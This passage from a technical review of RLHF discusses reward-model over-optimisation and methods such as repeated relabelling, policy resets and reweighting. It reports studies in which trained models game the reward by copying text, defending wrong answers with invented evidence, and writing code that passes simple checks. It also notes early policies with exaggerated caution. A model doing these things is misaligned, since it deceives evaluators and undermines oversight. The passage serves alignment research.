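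More labels can average out random disagreement. If each person independently picks the better response 63% of the time, a majority of 25 people picks it about 91% of the time. But picking the better response gets harder as the policy improves, because its responses become more alike in quality. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted 74% of choices between the starting model's responses and 67% of choices between those of the later policies. In *Llama 2*, the helpfulness reward model matched the labellers on 81% of pairs where they marked one response as significantly better, and on 55% where they saw almost no difference. Later rounds may therefore need more labels for the same improvement.

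Errors that labellers share don't average out. Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but said nothing about copying. Their policy learned to copy, and 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles were taken whole from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. The researchers suspect that some labellers mainly checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. Fresh labels could not correct the policy, because the labellers approved of the copying.

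The wording of the question can cause a similar problem. To collect data on harmful behaviour, Bai and colleagues had people provoke the chatbot and choose the *more* harmful of two responses. The reward model learned what to avoid from these labels, but they included few excellent replies to harmful requests. Some early policies responded to almost any sensitive message with the same exaggerated caution, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by training on more prompts about helpfulness, and planned to ask for the best response in future.

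### Wrong answers that persuade people

Training against human approval also selects for answers that look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes wrong answers harder to catch, using two tasks with known solutions. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs for difficult coding problems.

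The judges were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students who knew the programming language Python. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The study took 150 hours of their time.

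For the passages, Wen and colleagues trained policies against two reward models. One had learned from untimed judgements of answers to this kind of question. The other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer.

| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reward model from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |

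People's overall approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points, and people accepted wrong programs 18.3 points more often. A developer relying on these judgements would have concluded that training had improved the models.

After RLHF, the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. Their programs became less readable and made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, but still failed on harder cases. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had recognised deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on these unplanned errors.

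Three minutes is very little for a passage of that length, and people with more time would presumably catch more errors. The programming experiment also used a substitute for human labels. Because people mostly wrote two or three simple tests, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests available and 0 otherwise. This makes it less surprising that the model learned to pass simple tests. The results on passages are stronger evidence because both reward models were trained on real human judgements.

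This problem is serious for re-anchoring because each round shows people outputs that training has already selected for approval. People can remove the exploits they notice, but those they miss keep their high rewards, and the new labels will strengthen any that people prefer to correct answers. For example, Bai and colleagues found that their labellers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, although opening the links would have revealed the fault.

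### Abilities that nobody judges

New labels help only with the kinds of behaviour that people get to assess. Bai and colleagues collected 22,000 comparisons of RLHF policies, all about helpfulness and none from attempts to provoke harmful responses. If a later policy had become harmful in a new way, the reward model's scores for that behaviour would have depended on older data.

General abilities need separate tests, as the InstructGPT results showed. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on a range of standard benchmarks, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored as well as before or better. Larger models may therefore be less likely to lose general abilities during RLHF.

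*Llama 2* describes a model that got worse at one skill between rounds of training. Meta trained the early versions by rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on the highest-scoring responses. The third version, trained only on responses from the second, improved overall but became worse at writing poems that rhyme, which its developers noticed by reading its outputs. They then added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data. They report considerable improvement but give no figures, and this fix used the model's own past outputs instead of new judgements about rhyme.

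## Experiments that combine new labels with resets and averaging

A developer who collects new labels still has to choose a starting point for the next policy, such as the SFT model, the last policy or an average of earlier weights. Wolf and colleagues compared these starting points in a simulation, along with several ways of using the labels and reward models from earlier rounds.

### Four rounds with simulated labellers

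The policy was a 410-million-parameter model trained on example answers to AlpacaFarm instructions. The reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied both the labels and the gold reward.

In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better one. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model, starting from the same checkpoint each time, and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for most settings and four for one. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's responses to 2,000 held-out instructions.

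The KL penalty was extremely weak. At β = 0.0001, it subtracts only 0.02 points of reward when the policy moves 200 nats from the reference. In a similar set-up with the same gold model, Coste and colleagues needed β = 0.2, a penalty 2,000 times as strong, to stop over-optimisation of a single reward model. Their policy ended up with a clearly lower gold reward. The four-round experiments therefore test new labels and restarts with almost no effect from the penalty.

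### The effect of new labels

With only the first round of labels, the gold reward collapsed and fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. When the policy restarted from the SFT model in each round, the fourth-round policies kept a positive gold reward even at large distances. This held for all three ways of choosing the reward model's training data:

- the newest 1,000 labels only
- 1,000 labels drawn from all rounds so far
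- all labels so far, which makes 4,000 by the fourth round

Pooling all the labels worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. It improved the reward–KL frontier in every round, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that a stronger KL penalty did not change the frontier. The improvements became small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every setting.

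The policies trained with only the newest labels give the clearest evidence that the origin of labels matters. The first reward model was also trained on 1,000 labels, but these were for the SFT model's responses, and optimising against that reward model ended in collapse. Pooling labels from all rounds is harder to interpret because it also increases the number of labels. Drawing 1,000 labels from all rounds did only slightly better than using the newest 1,000, so most of pooling's advantage probably came from quantity. The comparison doesn't include a reward model trained on 4,000 labels of SFT responses, which would have separated the effects of origin and quantity.

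A thousand labels is also very few compared with the dataset Coste and colleagues used to train their reward models, which had comparisons for 46,000 prompts. Further labels help a reward model more when it has been trained on so few, so a developer with a large initial dataset should expect smaller improvements.

The figure of 200 nats may not apply to other projects either. Coste and colleagues, whose settings the later experiments mostly follow, estimated the KL divergence as half the average squared log ratio. This is accurate for small changes, but it turns a log ratio of 20 nats into 200. If Wolf and colleagues used the same estimate, their policies were much closer to the reference model than the figures indicate.

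### Why some over-optimisation remains

New labels make the reward model accurate for the responses that the last policy wrote. During training, the next policy comes to write similar responses and then moves on to different ones. To measure this, Wolf and colleagues rescaled the proxy and gold rewards to the same mean and variance and compared their distributions using the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The discrepancy fell as the policy's responses came to resemble the labelled ones, then rose as the policy moved further. The rise was fastest in the first round.

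This measure can reveal differences among the highest rewards that an average would hide, but it compares only how often each score occurs. Two reward models could have identical score distributions and still give high scores to different responses, so a low discrepancy does not guarantee that the models agree.

Gao and colleagues had predicted that repeated rounds would reduce the errors a reward model makes far from its training data, but not the losses from selecting responses that score high by chance. The remaining over-optimisation is consistent with this prediction, though the experiment did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

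The rounds are also not guaranteed to converge. A reward model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the responses of the policy it produces would give the same reward model. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem under which repeated retraining converges to a stable reward model, but one of its conditions is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition.

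The formula for the optimal policy suggests that β matters a great deal here. If retraining changes the difference between two responses' rewards by 0.001 points, their odds under the optimal policy change by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, at β = 0.0001, but by only 1% at β = 0.1. Training at the lower β stops long before it reaches the optimum, so the actual changes are smaller. A stronger penalty should still help successive rounds converge, because each new policy would stay closer to the responses that people had just labelled.

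### Three starting points

Restarting from the SFT model in every round was the most robust choice. It discards whatever the policy has learned, good or bad, and the policy must relearn the good parts by training against the improved reward model. This wastes training, because after four rounds the project has run 24,000 steps of PPO but the final policy has had only 6,000 of them.

Starting each round from the previous round's policy worked worst. The policy over-optimised in the first two rounds and did not recover, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the SFT model improved in every round with the same method of drawing labels, so the data alone can't explain the failure.

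Interpolation's results fell between those of continuing and restarting. Wolf and colleagues started each round from a weighted average of the last round's initial and final weights, with a weight of η on the final ones. If every round moves the weights by one unit in the same direction, the fourth round starts 3η units from the SFT model, compared with three units for continuing and zero for restarting. The average gold reward improved steadily from round to round but remained below that of the restarted policies. It rose much more with the larger reward models, and they suggest that interpolation might catch up after further rounds. Interpolation did not recover the seeds that had over-optimised badly.

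A possible reason comes from the approximation that interpolation averages log probabilities. In the three-response example, the reference gives the good answer 300 times as often as the exploit. If training makes the exploit ten times as likely as the good answer, interpolating halfway back to the reference makes it less than a fifth as likely as the good answer. But if training makes the exploit a billion times as likely, it is still about 1,800 times as likely after the same interpolation.

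### Why correcting the reward may not correct the policy

The starting point matters because it affects whether training can reach the optimal policy. At β = 0.0001, that policy depends almost entirely on the reward, since a one-point difference in reward outweighs nearly any difference in the starting probabilities. All three starting points therefore have practically the same optimum.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that the policy samples. Wolf and colleagues report that entropy fell during prolonged optimisation of the continued policies, and they blame this fall for the lack of progress.

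A policy that has learned an exploit can be very slow to recover, even after new labels correct the rewards. Suppose it chooses between a good answer, with probability p, and an exploit, with probability 1 − p. Ordinary gradient ascent changes the log odds at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is small. Compared with starting at p = 10%, reaching even odds takes about eight times as long from p = 1% and about 76 times as long from p = 0.1%. PPO rescales its updates, which can speed up recovery, but it still has to sample good answers. Restarting the policy from the SFT model avoids the problem because that model already gives the good answer more often than the exploit.

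New labels correct the reward, and a restart removes what the policy learned from the faulty reward. A policy that restarts with the old reward model will tend to find the same exploits again, which is also a limitation of Elastic Reset. If training instead continues from the current policy with a corrected reward model, the policy may be unable to unlearn the exploits.

### Combining reward models from different rounds

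A developer can keep the reward model from each round and combine these models instead of pooling the labels. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, averaging their weights and taking the lowest score. The last method, called *worst-case optimisation*, is meant to stop the policy from exploiting a response that one reward model overrates, provided at least one other model scores it correctly.

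With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores or weights worked about as well as using only the newest model, and pooling the labels worked better. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores and worst-case optimisation nearly caught up with pooling by the fourth round. Both of these methods run every reward model on each response, so the compute needed to train the policy grows with the number of rounds.

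Weight averaging worked better in the WARM experiments, but the reward models there all learned from the same comparisons, whereas here each learned from a different policy's responses. An exploit that only the latest policy produces appears only in the latest labels, so averaging in the older reward models would weaken the correction for that exploit.

### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues tried to keep the reward model accurate for the current policy without collecting any new labels. Their method, *off-policy corrected reward modelling*, retrains it on the original comparisons but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight for a pair of responses y₁ and y₀ is

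w = [π(y₁) / π_SFT(y₁)] · [π(y₀) / π_SFT(y₀)],

where π is the current policy. People's choices don't enter the formula, because they would judge the same pair in the same way whichever model wrote it. With unlimited labels, this weighting gives the reward model that best fits human choices between the current policy's responses.

In the three-response example, the policy trained at β = 0.5 gives the exploit 883 times as often as the SFT model and the good answer 0.30 times as often. A comparison between the exploit and the good answer therefore gets a weight of about 262, while one between the good and plain answers gets 0.012. But only six in 10,000 of the SFT model's pairs contain an exploit and a good answer, so a set of 1,000 labels has a 55% chance of containing no such comparison to reweight.

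Large weights also make the estimate noisy, because a few comparisons dominate it. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that is proportional to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. If the largest weight is 100, reaching the same bound takes about 10,000 times as many labels as when it is 1.

They therefore flattened the weights in their language-model experiments. They first replaced the pair's SFT probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% SFT and 10% current policy, which caps the ratio at 10. Then they raised the ratio to the power of 0.001. The largest possible weight is 10^0.001, or about 1.0023, and a pair that has become e⁵⁰ times less likely still has a weight of about 0.95.

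The method nevertheless produced large gains. The researchers had about 278,000 comparisons and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. After every 100,000 training samples, they retrained the reward model, moved the KL reference to the current policy and continued training. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

| Task and model | SFT model | Standard RLHF | Automatic labels | Corrected reward, three rounds |
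|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | – | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | – | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Instructions, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

The gain for Pythia 2.8B probably exaggerates the benefit, because standard RLHF did unusually badly there. DPO reached 64.8% with the same model.

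The method in the automatic labels column also retrains the reward model on the current policy's responses, but without asking anyone to judge them. It samples ten responses to a prompt, groups those with the same meaning and treats one from the largest group as preferred. It did worse than standard RLHF in three of the four tests. New responses seem to help little without reliable judgements of them.

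Ackermann and colleagues also tested parts of their method separately, using Pythia 1B, the summarisation task and one random seed:

| | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained, without any change to the reward model. The other 4.2 points may not come from reweighting either, because a newly trained reward model makes somewhat different random errors. Outputs that exploited the old model's errors may not score highly under the new one, even if all comparisons count equally. The tests don't include retraining with equal weights. Strengthening the weighting by raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no clear trend.

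The evidence for reweighting itself is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the whole procedure. The best evidence for reweighting comes from the two-dimensional toy problem, where the researchers used the weights without flattening and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds. The whole procedure needed no new labels and only increased training time from 549 to 653 minutes. Variety fell slightly, from 11.9 distinct meanings among 20 responses to 11.3.

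### Continuing before the policy collapses

Ackermann and colleagues continued from the last policy in each round and still made progress, so continuing doesn't always fail. For most of the Pythia models they used β = 0.05, which is 500 times the value in the four-round experiments, and they trained their first reward model on far more labels, so their policies probably had less damage to undo.

Labels can also arrive before much damage has occurred. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. Their policy had 9 billion parameters, and a reward model based on Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human raters. Training continued from the current weights, with a KL penalty towards an exponential moving average of the policy's weights.

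Earlier algorithms of this kind collapsed after a while. To prevent this, Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number to each training signal. If the reward model predicts that people will prefer one response 80% of the time, the two responses normally receive signals of +0.3 and −0.3. Adding 0.05, for example, changes these to +0.35 and −0.25. This gives training a slight overall bias towards the kinds of response the policy has just sampled.

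The complete algorithm also estimates how uncertain the reward model is and uses this to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a policy trained in the standard way on 200,000 labels of the starting model's responses. This is strong evidence that the timing and choice of labels can matter more than their number. It doesn't establish that continuing is better than restarting, because the two policies differ in several other ways. The researchers also predict a thousandfold reduction in the labels needed once the algorithm has a million labels, but this extrapolates well beyond their data.

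They built a version that pools all labels and restarts from the SFT model every 25,600 comparisons, much like the best design in the four-round experiments. They argue that restarting more often improves the policy but requires too much computation. Continuing without restarts avoids that computation, but a developer would need to notice a collapse early enough to return to an earlier checkpoint.

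### More labels or a stronger penalty

No published experiment seems to measure directly how much labelling a stronger KL penalty can replace, which a developer with a limited budget would want to know. Coste and colleagues varied the penalty and the number of labels, but separately. Ackermann and colleagues did the same, and found that ordinary PPO with the best penalty strength, β, still gave a lower gold reward than their full method. Wolf and colleagues kept β fixed and did not compare their settings with equal compute. Their four rounds took about 35 hours per seed on one Nvidia A100. With a single round, they could have used that time for a larger reward model or a search for a better β.

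A fair test would give each method the same number of labels and the same amount of computation, and would tune β separately for one large batch of labels and for several smaller rounds. It would also use people to label and judge the outputs. All the experiments in this section used models instead, which probably makes new labels look more reliable than they are.
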